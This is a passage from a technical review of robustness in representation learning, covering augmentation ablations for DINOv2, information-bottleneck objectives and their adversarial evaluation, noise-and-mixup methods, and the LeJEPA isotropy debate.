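SMA was best in every row, but on most of these tasks more than half of the gain came from masked pretraining itself, which also works with random masks. On the protein tasks, SMA also matched or beat ProteinBERT, whose designers used biological knowledge. In chemistry, it beat Uni-Mol, a model that uses the positions of atoms in space, on three of six tasks, after training on less than a tenth as many molecules.

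The chemistry results come closest to a test of robustness. Xie and colleagues divided the molecules by scaffold, or core structure, so the test molecules are of types missing from the labelled training data. But they report no scores for familiar types, so readers cannot tell whether SMA reduces the drop in performance on unfamiliar types or is simply a better predictor. They report the protein and physics results only as measures of predictive performance.

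Some expert knowledge also remains in the data. Of the 28 inputs for detecting the Higgs boson, physicists calculated seven from the other 21 because they expected those seven to be informative.

Xie and colleagues also tried SMA in two fields where experts already have good masks. On a collection of English-language tasks, it averaged 76.7, compared with 75.6 for hiding whole words and 73.4 for hiding random characters. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, SMA scored 78.5% without augmentation during fine-tuning, and hiding square patches scored 79.6%. With strong augmentation, SMA led by 86.1% to 84.3%. This hand-designed augmentation raised SMA's score by 7.6 points, far more than any difference between the masks.

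## Are hand-designed augmentations still needed when data are plentiful?

Hand-designed augmentation greatly helped the encoders of Xie and colleagues, but this was easier to achieve because their photographs came from only 100 ImageNet classes. When data are scarce, distorted copies can substitute for missing photographs. Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) tested whether the copies still matter when the real photographs are available. They retrained DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta had built with the usual crops, colour changes and blur, removing these distortions step by step and varying the training data from about 1.3 million images to 142 million.

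### How DINOv2 learns

DINOv2 uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The training program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph. The student sees all ten, and the teacher sees only the large ones. Each network then describes a crop by giving probabilities to about 128,000 categories that no person has defined. If the student sees crop *u* and the teacher sees a different crop *v* of the same photograph, the loss is

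$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = -\sum_{k} t_k(v)\,\log s_k(u)$$

where *t*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category *k*. The student might see only a dog's ear, and it has to give the answer that the teacher gives for most of the dog. Both networks could cheat by putting every image into one category, so a balancing step spreads the teacher's answers across the categories.

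Only the student learns from the loss. The teacher's weights θₜ slowly follow the student's weights θₛ:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$$

With *m* = 0.999, about half of the teacher comes from the student's last 700 steps, so the teacher is a steadier version of the student.

For the second loss, the program hides between 10% and 50% of the patches in about half of the student's large crops, and the student predicts the teacher's output for the hidden patches. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) kept both losses for the much larger successor to DINOv2.

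Knowledge about colour and blur comes in through the crops, not through these losses. *VISReg* (2026), a newer method that borrows its augmentations from the DINO family, has an 80% chance of changing a crop's colours, a 50% chance of blurring it, a 20% chance of turning it grey and a 20% chance of inverting its bright pixels.

### Enforcing invariance and enlarging the dataset

Such distortions could help in two ways. They enforce invariance, because if one crop of a dog is reddish and the other bluish, the student can match the teacher only by ignoring the tint. They also effectively enlarge the dataset, because the network sees a slightly different version of each image in every pass through the data. Ordinary training recipes do both at once. Moutakanni and colleagues separated these effects by comparing four settings, all of which keep the hidden patches.

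| Setting | Crops | Colour changes, blur and similar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | random area, resized | drawn separately for each crop |
| Shared | random area, resized | drawn once and applied to all crops of an image |
| Crop with resizing | random area, resized | none |
| Crop only | fixed window, not resized | none |

In the shared setting, all ten crops of the dog may be reddish in one pass and bluish in the next. This still effectively enlarges the dataset, but training doesn't push the encoder to ignore the tint, because the crops being compared always share it. The difference between the original and shared settings therefore measures the contribution of enforced invariance, and the difference between the shared setting and crops with resizing measures the benefit of the extra variety.

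The original setting beat the shared one by 1.3 points when the encoders trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images, but by only 0.4 points when they trained on 142 million. Enforcing invariance to colour and blur therefore contributed little to accuracy once there were enough images. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the dataset, which more real data can do instead.

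The crop-only setting also did well. After training on ImageNet-22k, a collection of about 14 million images, the encoder reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 74.8% on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by the original procedure. This 9.2-point drop is smaller than the 12 points most ImageNet models lose, but more accurate models usually lose fewer points anyway. We can't conclude that the encoder has effective robustness without comparing its two scores with the trend line for standard models.

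These results are consistent with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, in which colour counts as content unless the augmentation changes it. The theorem implies only that a crop-only encoder may keep colour information, and such an encoder can still represent the dog. A linear probe is trained with labels, so it can learn to disregard the colour. Chen and colleagues worried that an encoder that could match crops by colour would learn little else, but with this much data that evidently did not happen.

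### Where removing augmentations helped and hurt

Removing the augmentations often improved the results on satellite and medical images. The score on VinDr, a collection of X-rays, rose from 80.0 to 82.5. This fits the concern of Sowrirajan and colleagues that distortions designed for everyday photographs can remove what matters in an X-ray. On company logos, however, the score fell from 80.1 to 76.9, possibly because companies print the same logo in different colours, so ignoring colour helps.

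Enforced invariance can also remove information that other tasks need. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) tested how well an image's rotation can be predicted from different encoders' representations. DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo, which match augmented views, did worse than masked autoencoders (MAE) and I-JEPA. I-JEPA predicts the representations of hidden patches from visible ones and needs no colour changes or blur. The comparison is not quite fair, because the MAE and I-JEPA models were larger or had trained on more data. MAE and I-JEPA did worse on tasks where invariance is useful.

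### The knowledge that stays in

Cropping still relies on domain knowledge, as Tamkin and colleagues showed with patchwork images, and a table of blood measurements has no neighbouring parts to crop. Even the crop-only setting is therefore not domain-agnostic in Xie and colleagues' strict sense. Unlike resized crops, though, it does not assume that an object remains the same object at a different size.

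The choice of images matters too. To assemble the 142 million images, Meta's researchers selected web images similar to those in existing, carefully chosen datasets. Siméoni and colleagues tested this kind of selection in shorter training runs for DINOv3. Accuracy on ImageNet was 86.7% with images retrieved by similarity and 84.8% with unselected images. On iNaturalist, where the task is to tell species apart, it was 86.0% and 70.1%. The final DINOv3 data combine images retrieved this way, 1,689 million others that a clustering program chose for balance, and several public datasets. One training batch in ten comes entirely from ImageNet-1k.

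The gap may therefore be smaller on 142 million images partly because they cover the test subjects better, and not only because there are more of them. Moving from augmentation to curated data replaces a list of harmless distortions with a list of relevant pictures. The second list is usually easier to write for a new field, but it still requires domain-specific knowledge.

### Model size and training length

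Moutakanni and colleagues found that larger encoders lose more performance when trained without the augmentations. A larger network can memorise more of its training images, so it probably needs more variety. The leading encoders have grown quickly, from 1.1 billion weights in DINOv2 to 6.7 billion in DINOv3, so the amount of data that is enough for one model may not be enough for the next.

Augmentations also matter more when training is short. A laboratory limited to brief runs on ImageNet-1k will find hand-designed augmentations essential, but they may hardly matter with more images and computing time. Moutakanni and colleagues suggest that limited computing budgets helped create the belief that this kind of training depends on them.

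*You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. Chou trained 522 image classifiers with labels on ImageNet-1k and varied the minimum crop size, with smaller crops distorting the images more.

| Passes through the data | Crops of at least 2.5% of the image | Crops of at least 25% of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| 90 | 76.8% | 77.2% |
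| 300 | 79.8% | 78.9% |

Strong cropping lowered scores by 2.6 points in the shortest runs and raised them by 0.9 in the longest, probably because of repetition. Chou's networks saw the same labelled photographs up to 300 times, and small crops make the photographs harder to memorise. So a longer run on a fixed dataset increases the need for variety, while a larger dataset reduces it. This agrees with Moutakanni and colleagues that augmentation acts as extra data. The effect of training length seems to differ between the two studies, perhaps because in training without labels the distortions also help the network find useful features sooner.

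### A case in which more data cannot help

The strongest theoretical objection to replacing augmentation with data comes from Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. They analyse linear models, for which they can calculate the best encoder exactly. Each input consists of *k* important components and some irrelevant ones that contain only noise, and the encoder has *k* outputs. It succeeds if it keeps the important components and drops the rest.

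Van Assel and colleagues analyze an augmentation that adds a general distortion and a second distortion of the same form as the irrelevant noise, with α² times the noise's variance. They prove that a model trained with labels ignores the noise given enough examples, whatever the augmentation. Different examples with the same label contain different noise, so the model can learn from the labels that the noise is irrelevant. Without labels, the model ignores the noise only if α exceeds a threshold, even with infinitely many examples.

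Suppose there is one important component with variance *s* and one irrelevant component with variance *v*. The general distortion adds variance *a* to the first and none to the second. For methods that match two views, which they call joint embedding, the condition is then

$$\alpha^2 > \frac{a}{s}$$

and for methods that reconstruct the original input it is

$$\alpha^2 > \frac{v\,(s+a)}{s^2} - 1$$

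The first condition means that the augmentation must disturb the noise more than the important component, relative to the variance of each. Otherwise the noise is the more stable of the two across views, and the encoder prefers it. The second condition depends on the size of the noise, because a method that reconstructs the input gains most by keeping whatever varies most. With *s* = 4 and *a* = 1, the thresholds are:

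| Variance of the irrelevant noise | Matching views: α² above | Reconstruction: α² above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | none needed |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 30.3 |

Reconstruction therefore needs less knowledge of the noise when the noise is weak, and much more when it is strong.

The theorem and the DINOv2 results are compatible. DINOv2's encoder has far more outputs than the theorem allows, so it can keep some irrelevant information without losing the relevant information, and the labelled probe can separate the two. Crops also change some irrelevant properties, such as the background, so even the crop-only setting includes some useful distortion. But the theorem describes a real risk. For example, if each microscope photograph has its own strong noise pattern, two crops of one photograph may share that pattern, and collecting more photographs will not make the encoder discard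 it.

### Training on damaged images

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on CIFAR-10. They corrupted all the training images in one way, for example with artificial fog, and trained encoders either with the usual augmentations alone or with extra fog added to them. On equally foggy test images, the extra fog raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1% at the second-highest severity. At the highest severity, it raised the accuracy of VICReg, another method that matches views, from 43.5% to 70.9%.

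Adding the matching distortion improved SimCLR in 67.5% of 80 combinations of damage type and severity, but made it worse for brightness changes and for spatter, which covers parts of the picture. The distortion did not have to match the damage in strength, so a rough idea of what is wrong with the images can be enough.

They then compared three methods on damaged photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The arrows show accuracy at the mildest and the most severe level.

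| Method | Pixelation | Random noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (matches views) | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| BYOL (matches views) | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |
| MAE (reconstructs pixels) | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |

Van Assel and colleagues attribute MAE's larger performance losses to its objective. This is plausible, but each method also kept its default augmentations, which include blur and colour changes for DINO and BYOL but not for MAE. The larger losses could therefore come from the objective, the augmentations or both. The encoders were also trained on damaged images, so the table mostly shows how well each method learns from bad data. A robustness test would train the encoders on clean images and test them on damaged ones.

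### Resistance to noise and blur

Moutakanni and colleagues also did not test whether a crop-only encoder copes with noise or blur. Their datasets measure transfer to other subjects and sources. The encoder might do worse on damaged images than its accuracy on undamaged ones suggests, because it never saw distortions such as blur. Mintun and colleagues showed how much prior exposure to a distortion can matter.

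Later studies have measured the corruption robustness of models that rely mainly on masking, with mixed results. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) tested an MAE on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Accuracy stayed above 75% for many of them, including all the weather effects, motion blur and JPEG compression, but fell faster under noise. This MAE had already been fine-tuned with labels, so the result does not show how robust the pretrained representation was by itself.

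*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, which learn from video by predicting the representations of hidden parts. Under six corruptions at three levels of severity, V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate of the models compared, with V-JEPA 2 close behind. V-JEPA 2.1 also kept the largest share of its accuracy under five of the six corruptions, with especially wide margins for noise, snow and brightness. The paper's explanation is that training does little to make a model keep surface details if noisy and clean versions of a scene lead to almost the same prediction target. That may be right, but testing it would require training the same model with and without colour changes and blur.

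Evidence from medical images is mixed. *US-JEPA* (2026) trained two ultrasound encoders by predicting hidden representations and compared them with URFM, an earlier ultrasound model. On one dataset, severe blur cut URFM's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) from 92.1 to 41.8, while the new encoders still scored 69.5 and 78.4. On another dataset, severe speckle, the grainy noise typical of ultrasound, reduced the performance of the two encoders by 0.6% and 9.8%, and that of URFM by 44.1%.

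*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested how four encoders of the same general type, trained on 78,468 chest X-rays, respond to noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and two kinds of attack. In the worst case, the cosine similarity between the representations of an X-ray and its altered copy fell to 0.33 (the maximum is 1). The largest loss in diagnostic performance was 0.12 AUC, for I-JEPA under an attack. Further training on both clean and altered images raised the similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case and improved diagnosis for most of the encoders.

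Masking without colour changes or blur can produce fairly robust encoders, but not reliably. None of these studies varied the augmentations while keeping the data and objective fixed, as Moutakanni and colleagues did for accuracy. The effect of data scale on corruption robustness without augmentation is still unclear.

### What recent encoders use

Developers of newer encoders have not generally dropped hand-designed distortions. It is unclear whether DINOv3 still uses colour changes and blur. Siméoni and colleagues describe its crops and hidden patches in detail, but their list of training settings omits colour changes and blur and refers to the published code for the rest. Because they kept most of the DINOv2 method, the omission is only weak evidence that they removed either one.

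Other methods explicitly use hand-designed augmentations. *VISReg* uses ten crops per image on ImageNet-1k, with the full set of colour changes and blur. *PhiJEPA* (2026) trains in a similar way to I-JEPA but adds distortions, which I-JEPA does not use. It changes colours, blurs, inverts bright pixels and adds noise, each with its own probability, and by default only about 5% of images receive none of these changes. In several variants, the network takes the distorted image and predicts the representation that a teacher computes from the clean one.

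When data are scarce, augmentations designed for the domain still have a clear advantage. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species, about 50 per species. With only resized crops and flips, SimCLR did much worse than training with labels. Augmentations adapted to plants gave the best results without labels and nearly matched training with labels. Moummad and colleagues also found that the standard augmentations for photographs suit this task poorly, because telling similar species apart depends on fine details.

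The most informative case with plentiful data is Meta's Perception Encoder, which learns from captioned images. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved a CLIP-style training recipe one change at a time, keeping the computing budget and the set of 2.3 billion images fixed. Near the end of this sequence, they added heavy cropping, changes to brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips. Average accuracy on six test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and ImageNet, rose by 0.7 points. Accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, rose by 2.4 points.

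ObjectNet alone accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7-point average gain, and the other five test sets improved by just under 0.4 points on average. Other changes to the recipe helped more, including higher image resolution at the end of training (1.4 points) and larger batches (1.1). Bolya and colleagues still consider augmentation important, especially for unlikely scenes. In these experiments, the network saw each image about ten times on average, so even with billions of images, the distortions had some repetition to offset. The researchers also give reasons specific to pictures, such as that brightness changes help with dark scenes and documents.

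## Does limiting what a representation carries make it robust?

Augmentations give an encoder examples of what it should ignore. The information bottleneck is meant to achieve the same result without such examples, by training the encoder to keep information that predicts the label and discard as much of the rest as possible. If the representation contains no information about a wall in the image, for example, the pattern on that wall can't affect the classifier's prediction.

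The method measures the contents of a representation in bits. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *X*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. For an input *X*, a label *Y* and a representation *Z*, the objective is

$$\min_{Z}\; -I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

The first term rewards information about the label, the second penalises information about the input, and β sets the balance. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) describes the ideal as a representation with *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z*), which keeps exactly as much information as the label requires. For CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, that is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per image, while an uncompressed image takes up 24,576 bits. Fischer suspects that networks are easy to attack because they retain far more than this. If a feature predicts the label only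 weakly, a compressed representation should give it little weight, so an attacker would have to change it a lot to have an effect. He offers this as a hypothesis to test, without a proof.

The objective uses no knowledge of the field beyond the labels, so it cannot help against spurious features. In the two-feature example, an encoder that can keep only one yes-or-no value does best by keeping *X*₂, the better predictor in the pooled data, even if *X*₂ is the scanner mark. Compression is likely to help only when the disturbance affects something unrelated to the label, such as noise or blur.

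### The VIB and CEB objectives

Mutual information is very hard to compute for a deep network, so researchers minimise an approximation. They first make the encoder random. For an input *x*, it outputs the centre of a Gaussian distribution *p*(*z*|*x*), and the representation *z* is a random draw from it. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y \mid z) + \beta \log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z)}\Big]$$

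and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y \mid z) + e^{-\rho} \log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid y)}\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, computed on the noisy representation. The second measures how far the distribution of *z* for a given input is from a reference distribution. VIB uses the same reference *q*(*z*) for every input, while CEB uses a separate one for each class. If every picture of a dog produced exactly the reference distribution for dogs, the representation would carry no information about the picture except that it contains a dog.

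When the noise has variance 1, the second term of CEB averages to ½‖*f*(*x*) − μ_*y*‖², where *f*(*x*) is the encoder's output before the noise and μ_*y* is a learned centre for class *y*. Training therefore pulls the outputs for all dogs towards one point, and the noise blurs the differences that remain between them. Without this pull, the network could scale up its outputs until the noise no longer mattered. VIB pulls all classes towards the same point, so its second term also penalises the information about the label that its first term rewards. Lowering ρ strengthens the compression by raising the second term's weight, from 0.007 at ρ = 5 to 1 at ρ = 0.

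### Attacks on CEB networks

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, tried to train 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ρ, none of them on adversarial examples. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y))\big)$$

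Each step moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and Proj brings the image back within the attack's budget. (This is the version for the ℓ∞ norm.)

An ordinary network kept 8% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and 66% under an ℓ2 attack. The best CEB networks scored over 80% under the ℓ2 attack, and many of them also withstood the ℓ∞ attack better than a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. That training lowered the network's ordinary accuracy to 87.3%, while the CEB networks stayed between 93.9% and 95.1%. Lower values of ρ generally gave more resistance, but below ρ = 1 the networks learned nothing. On ImageNet, CEB raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under an ℓ2 attack from 0.3% to 19.8%.

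A generic objective had apparently beaten a defence designed for the attack. But PGD uses the gradient of the loss to find nearby images that the model gets wrong. If the loss is almost flat or very jagged around an image, the gradient does not lead to those images, and the attack fails even though they exist. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, or obfuscated gradients.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) found several signs that weak attacks make these models look more robust than they are. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a one-step attack was allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.5. That is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier should score above 10%, yet variational information bottleneck (VIB) networks did. Projected gradient descent (PGD),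 restarted from many random points, reduced their accuracy to zero with changes of at most 0.2. On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks scored higher under the standard PGD attack than an adversarially trained network, which scored 45.8%. This suggests that the attack was ineffective.

Korshunova and colleagues then combined stronger attacks that use several loss functions and many restarts. Ordinary networks fell to 0% accuracy. The accuracy of CEB networks varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the best network kept 15.8%. They conclude that earlier work overestimated the adversarial robustness of bottleneck models, and they leave open whether a bottleneck gives any reliable advantage over no defence. Their networks were smaller than those of Fischer and Alemi, so 15.8% is not a corrected score for the original experiment. Their findings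 do cast doubt on one of the original results. An undefended network beat the adversarially trained one under the ℓ2 attack by 66% to 45.7%, which Fischer and Alemi took as proof that adversarial training generalises badly to other attacks. The ℓ2 attack may instead have failed on the undefended network.

A small artificial problem suggests that training may not even find the compressed solution. Korshunova and colleagues constructed data in which the sign of one feature always gives the correct label, and the sign of a second, much smaller feature gives it 90% of the time. A classifier therefore needs only one bit, the sign of the first feature. A VIB classifier still used both features, so shifting the second by 1 was enough to cause errors.

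Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, propose a newer bottleneck variant with a term that discourages overconfident predictions. They also found adversarial gains: models trained with VIB, CEB or their own variant all resisted attacks better than ordinarily trained models, though mostly with somewhat lower accuracy when not under attack. One of their two image attacks takes a single gradient step, the kind that gave misleading results on the handwritten digits. Their results on film reviews may be more informative, because those attacks misspell words or swap in synonyms and do not follow gradients.

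### The gains on corrupted images

This criticism does not apply to Fischer and Alemi's corruption results. A program that adds fog or noise to a photograph does not use the model's gradients, so obfuscated gradients cannot inflate the score. The table gives error rates on ImageNet and the average over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. AutoAugment is the set of image edits that Mintun and colleagues also tested.

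| Network | Undamaged, ordinary | Undamaged, CEB | Damaged, ordinary | Damaged, CEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 22.8% | 60.9% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 + AutoAugment | 22.5% | 21.9% | 50.8% | 49.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 + AutoAugment | 21.8% | 20.2% | 48.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.4% | 21.6% | 56.8% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-152 + AutoAugment | 20.7% | 19.9% | 45.2% | 43.3% |
| Wide ResNet-152 + AutoAugment | 20.7% | 19.3% | 45.5% | 41.8% |

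CEB lowered the error on damaged images by 1.8 to 4.9 points, always more than it did on undamaged ones. This is decent evidence of a modest effect, although Fischer and Alemi trained ten CEB networks for each ordinary one and reported the one with the best accuracy on undamaged images, which slightly favors CEB. The hand-designed edits lowered the ResNet-50's error by 10.1 points, compared with 4.0 for CEB. When the edits were already in use, CEB reduced the error by less than half as much, unless the network was also wider.

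The gains are also uneven. For the plain ResNet-50, CEB lowered the error by an average of 7.7 points on the three kinds of noise and 3.1 points on the other twelve corruptions. It hardly helped with frosted-glass blur (0.8 points). CEB adds noise to a late layer during training, so it may be partly preparing the network for noisy images.

The evidence from CIFAR-10-C is weaker. A network with ρ = 0 had a mean corruption error of 52.0 (relative to a baseline model, lower is better), compared with 61.2 for a network with ρ = 5. The comparison included no ordinary network, and the changes made to the training images included brightness and contrast, which are also two of the test corruptions. It is also unclear how the ρ = 0 network was trained, since Fischer and Alemi write that only networks with ρ of at least 1 trained successfully.

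### A bottleneck for CLIP

Ruan and colleagues tried compression on CLIP, a model that was already fairly robust. While fine-tuning it, they penalised the entropy of its representation, which measures the total information the representation carries. That total includes information about the environment, such as the style of a drawing, so a low entropy limits this information too.

CLIP averaged 52.6% accuracy on the shifted test sets before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered this to 50.0% without the entropy bottleneck and to 51.3% with it. The bottleneck therefore prevented half of the drop, but CLIP was still more accurate on these test sets without fine-tuning.

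### Noise and mixing in hidden layers

A network can also learn to tolerate disturbed representations without any penalty on information. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, do this by combining noise with mixup. At each training step, their method (NFM) picks a layer *k* at random, which may be the input itself. It runs two batches of examples up to that layer, blends their representations *g*ₖ(*x*) and *g*ₖ(*x*′), and disturbs the blend:

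$$\tilde g = (1 + \sigma_{m}\,\xi_{m}) \odot \big(\lambda\, g_k(x) + (1-\lambda)\, g_k(x')\big) + \sigma_{a}\,\xi_{a}$$

Here ξₘ and ξₐ are random noise, σₘ and σₐ set their strength, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The rest of the network has to predict the two labels in the same proportion λ. Because the multiplicative noise grows with the representation, the network cannot make it negligible by scaling up its outputs.

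Lim and colleagues prove that training with weak noise and blending is approximately the same as ordinary training with extra terms that depend on the network's first and second derivatives. These terms favour smooth functions, whose predictions change little when the input changes slightly. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, under the strongest noise tested.

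| Training | Undamaged | White noise | Black and white specks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 23.5% | 15.1% |
| Noise on the inputs | 76.1% | 37.6% | 23.0% |
| Mixup on the inputs | 80.3% | 33.4% | 16.2% |
| Mixup in hidden layers | 79.7% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| NFM | 80.9% | 55.3% | 34.4% |

NFM clearly does better than noise or mixing alone, without losing ordinary accuracy. But the white-noise test is close to the training, since NFM can add white noise directly to the input. The specks are also noise, though of a different kind. On six corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, NFM was best on four kinds of noise but only competitive on snow. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under moderate white noise from 67.0% to 72.0%, but mixing in hidden layers without noise already reached 70.3%.

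NFM networks also resisted PGD attacks better than ordinary networks did, though not as well as adversarially trained ones. The attacks took only seven steps, so given the experience with CEB, this result needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks.

### Image edits in NoisyMix

*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) extends NFM and reports much larger gains. It raised accuracy from 39.2% to 52.3% on ImageNet-C and from 36.2% to 45.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

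However, Erichson and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored NoisyMix to vision and that it does not apply directly to language. It uses AugMix's image edits, such as rotating, shearing and reducing the number of colour levels. It also adds a consistency loss that penalises the network for giving different predictions for an image and its edited copy. AugMix alone reached 48.3% on ImageNet-C and 41.0% on ImageNet-R. Without the three noise corruptions, NoisyMix's lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C shrinks from 4.0 to 1.9 points.

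They also trained networks with some of the components left out, which separates the generic part from the rest:

| Components | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| Noise | 79.1% | 49.5% |
| Mixing | 81.8% | 53.2% |
| Mixing and noise | 80.2% | 58.7% |
| Image edits | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Image edits, mixing and noise | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| All of these and the consistency loss | 81.3% | 71.9% |

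Mixing and noise add 11.3 points on damaged images, and image edits alone add 16.6. Mixing and noise still add 4.6 points when combined with the edits.

Some of the robustness carries over to new tasks. Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Starting from a NoisyMix network instead of an ordinary one raised accuracy from 48.8% to 60.3% on noisy images, but only from 86.5% to 88.9% on images with other corruptions.

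### An even spread for unknown tasks

VIB and CEB use the label to decide what to discard. An encoder trained without labels may later be used for tasks that were unknown during training, so discarding anything is risky. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that such an encoder should spread its information evenly, so that its representations follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction.

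For a linear probe trained on labels with a fixed amount of noise, Balestriero and LeCun show that the uncertainty of the probe's weights is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the main directions of the representation. Two directions with variance 1 each give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give about 10.5 with the same total variance. If the probe also penalizes large weights, as is common, the uneven representation has a larger systematic error than the even one on at least one task. For probes that average over nearby examples, they prove under some regularity conditions that the isotropic Gaussian is the unique best shape.

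LeJEPA trains an encoder to give different views of an image similar representations, and adds a loss term, SIGReg, to make the distribution of representations Gaussian. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that the views still depend on prior knowledge of the data.

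In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, disputed both the method and the goal. They constructed batches of 256 representations that had 64 numbers each but varied in only 32 directions. SIGReg's test accepted 90% of these batches as isotropic. Using more random directions does not help, because the limit comes from the size of the batch. If the representations vary in *r* of *d* directions, the variances of the projections differ from one another by an amount that one has to detect against sampling error:

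$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)} \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{2}{\text{batch size}}$$

With *d* = 64 and *r* = 48, the left side is 0.010. The right side is 0.008 for a batch of 256 and 0.002 for a batch of 1,024, so the difference is visible only with the larger batch. In an encoder trained with SIGReg on small photographs, the effective number of directions was only 40 out of 64 at the end of training.

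Das and Chaudhari object to this goal because an isotropic Gaussian requires the length of a representation to be independent of its direction. Matching views works against this. When the views of an ambiguous image disagree, shortening their representations reduces the penalty, so ambiguous images end up with shorter representations. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with terms that control lengths and directions separately. On 100 ImageNet classes, a linear probe reached 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with the new terms and enforced independence, and 81.0% with the new terms alone. They add that the optimality argument for linear probes concerns the worst possible task, while natural tasks have structure that an uneven representation can exploit. The accuracy differences are small, but they support the view that strict isotropy is unnecessary.

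This dispute is mainly about accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun's theory covers unknown tasks but assumes that the data distribution stays the same, and their main results concern probe accuracy and training stability. Neither the theory nor the results show how a representation behaves when the distribution shifts.

Das and Chaudhari do include two experiments related to robustness. The length of a representation was a good indicator that an image was unfamiliar. It distinguished heavily pixelated photographs from normal ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.99), and galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans fairly well (0.80 to 0.95). It missed mild blur and contrast changes because the augmentations had made the encoder insensitive to them. Detecting unusual images is useful, but it doesn't make the classifier's answers correct.

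The other experiment measures accuracy under a shift from day to night. One encoder was trained on colour images and another on depth images, all taken in daylight, and a linear classifier identified which of 18 scenes an image showed. At night, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 30.3% with colour images and from 79.3% to 71.6% with depth images. Both encoders used the new regulariser, so the test does not show whether the shape of the representation affects robustness. The large difference comes from the choice of sensor, and could have been predicted by anyone who knows that darkness changes colours far more than measured distances.

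## Does adversarial training protect against attacks and tasks it never saw?

Noisy Feature Mixup disturbs a network's representations at random, but an attacker looks for the most harmful change. Adversarial training therefore prepares the network for the worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

*A*(*x*) is the threat model, the set of permitted versions of the input *x*. The inner maximum finds the version on which the network *f* has the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss. If *A*(*x*) contains only *x*, this is ordinary training.

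The usual threat model contains every input within a small distance of *x* under the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Any list of numbers has a norm, so the same program runs on photographs, speech or tables. But the threat model assumes that no change inside the set alters the correct answer, and that changes outside the set can be ignored. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit lets each pixel change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. In a table of blood tests, 3% of the range might separate a healthy value from a dangerous one for one substance and be insignificant for another. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel doesn't change its meaning but can change many pixel values by far more than 3%.

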